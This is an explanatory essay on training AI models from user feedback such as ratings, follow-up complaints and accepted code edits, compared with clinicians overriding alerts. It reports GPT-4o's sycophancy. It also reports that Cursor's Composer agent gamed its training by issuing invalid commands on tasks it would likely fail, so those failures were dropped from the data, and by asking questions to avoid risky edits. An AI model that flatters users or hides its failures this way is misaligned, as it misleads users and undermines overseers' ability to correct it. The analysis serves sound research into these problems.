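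OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it launched the update, and its general tests gave good results. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured the same preference that the model had just learned to satisfy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

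In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If ChatGPT encourages someone to quit a job, they may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a month later, but the rating would stay positive.

### Feedback in chat logs

People also give feedback in what they type next, such as "that's wrong" or the same request in different words. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Penda's clinicians, by contrast, hardly ever gave a thumbs-down. This difference is not good evidence that AI Consult was better, because a satisfied chatbot user has no reason to comment on the last answer.

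*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in more than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations. The study counted a rephrased request as negative feedback, which probably explains part of the difference. It also found that praise can be misleading, because some users thanked the model after pressing it into giving a harmful answer that it should have refused.

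Users also complain when a model is right to refuse. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on about 572 such complaints in a training set of 186,000 examples, or 0.3%. With the corrections, their reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases involving sensitive requests, compared with 28.5% without them. On ordinary requests, where the model should help, the uncorrected version did better, at 97% compared with 72%. It had apparently learned to penalize refusals of any kind. The labeling errors all pushed the model in the same direction, whereas random errors would have partly cancelled out.

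Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is for training. Liu and colleagues used the content of users' complaints to improve a model's answers to short questions, but its answers to longer, more complex questions did not improve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback works and that the usual way of testing it is flawed.

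They asked a large and a small model to revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, the large model fixed 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while the small model fixed 26% without feedback and 53% with it. For the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, they asked another AI model to judge which revision was better. It chose the fixed one in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. A laboratory that relied on such a judge could conclude that its users' complaints were worthless.

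The figures for real conversations are unreliable because an AI model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed with human annotators only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors themselves. In that experiment, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

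Even useful feedback may apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that does not mean every pasta recipe should be vegan. An AI model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to filter the feedback classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should affect answers to other users. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes splitting each piece of feedback into parts that should change the model's normal behaviour, parts that apply only under certain conditions, and parts it should not learn from. Singh and colleagues' five types of clinical override serve much the same purpose.

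### Training on accepted and rejected code

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which he or she can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor's researchers explain how they train it on these responses. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then:

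Expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores higher by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%. A version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative to the old rate, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Hospitals would welcome such a result for their alerts, but the method suits code completion better. It gives the same reward for showing nothing whether or not the programmer needed a suggestion. That matters little in an editor, where the programmer can just type the line, but a doctor who never sees a vaccine reminder may not think of the vaccine.

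Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a comparison run with users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer twice learned to avoid penalties instead of doing better work. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which removed those failures from the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The researchers noticed that it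 was editing less and changed the reward.

In the clinic, cases go missing from the training data because of clinicians' choices, but Composer shows that a model can learn to remove its own failures from the data. The second episode also makes it harder to interpret Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent may be recognising when it is unsure, which would help the person supervising it, or it may be asking because that is a safe way to avoid a penalty.

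Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an automated test because they are trying to get something done. The argument is fair for faults that users notice, such as an agent that stops writing code. But the people who tried the GPT-4o update did not catch its flattery, because they liked it.

### Where the comparison with clinics breaks down

A programmer approving an agent's commands is in much the same position as a doctor closing alerts. Both have relevant training, and both get many requests that need no response. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract often asks because they don't know the subject, so they may be unable to recognise a bad answer. Their acceptance is weaker evidence that the answer is good than a clinician's would be.

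Even coding agents now have users who cannot check the code. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic asked whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. A laboratory that weighted users by skill, as Singh and colleagues propose for clinicians, would usually have to guess that skill from the conversation. It would also have to allow for the fact that novices are still the best judges of what they wanted.

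Outcomes are also harder to observe than in a clinic. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and a company can check whether the code is still in use a month later. But the company may never learn how advice about a marriage or a legal dispute turned out.

A chatbot is also much easier to leave than a hospital tool. A hospital usually provides one sepsis model, and a nurse cannot replace it with a competitor's. A chatbot user can open a rival product in seconds, and may do so only for some questions. For example, someone who gets two bad answers about tax might take all later tax questions to another company and keep using the first chatbot for recipes. The first company still counts this person as an active user, but it no longer receives the kind of question its chatbot handled badly.

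Laboratories have some advantages over hospitals. The same company often trains the model and runs the product, so a complaint does not have to pass from a hospital to a vendor. The company can also show different versions to randomly chosen users and get results in days. It could learn about people who left by asking a sample of users a week later whether the answer had worked and whether they had turned to something else. Volunteers could also share their logs from several products. An independent tool recorded the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, so they come from eight coding agents. A collection like this could show a developer giving up on one agent and finishing the job with another.
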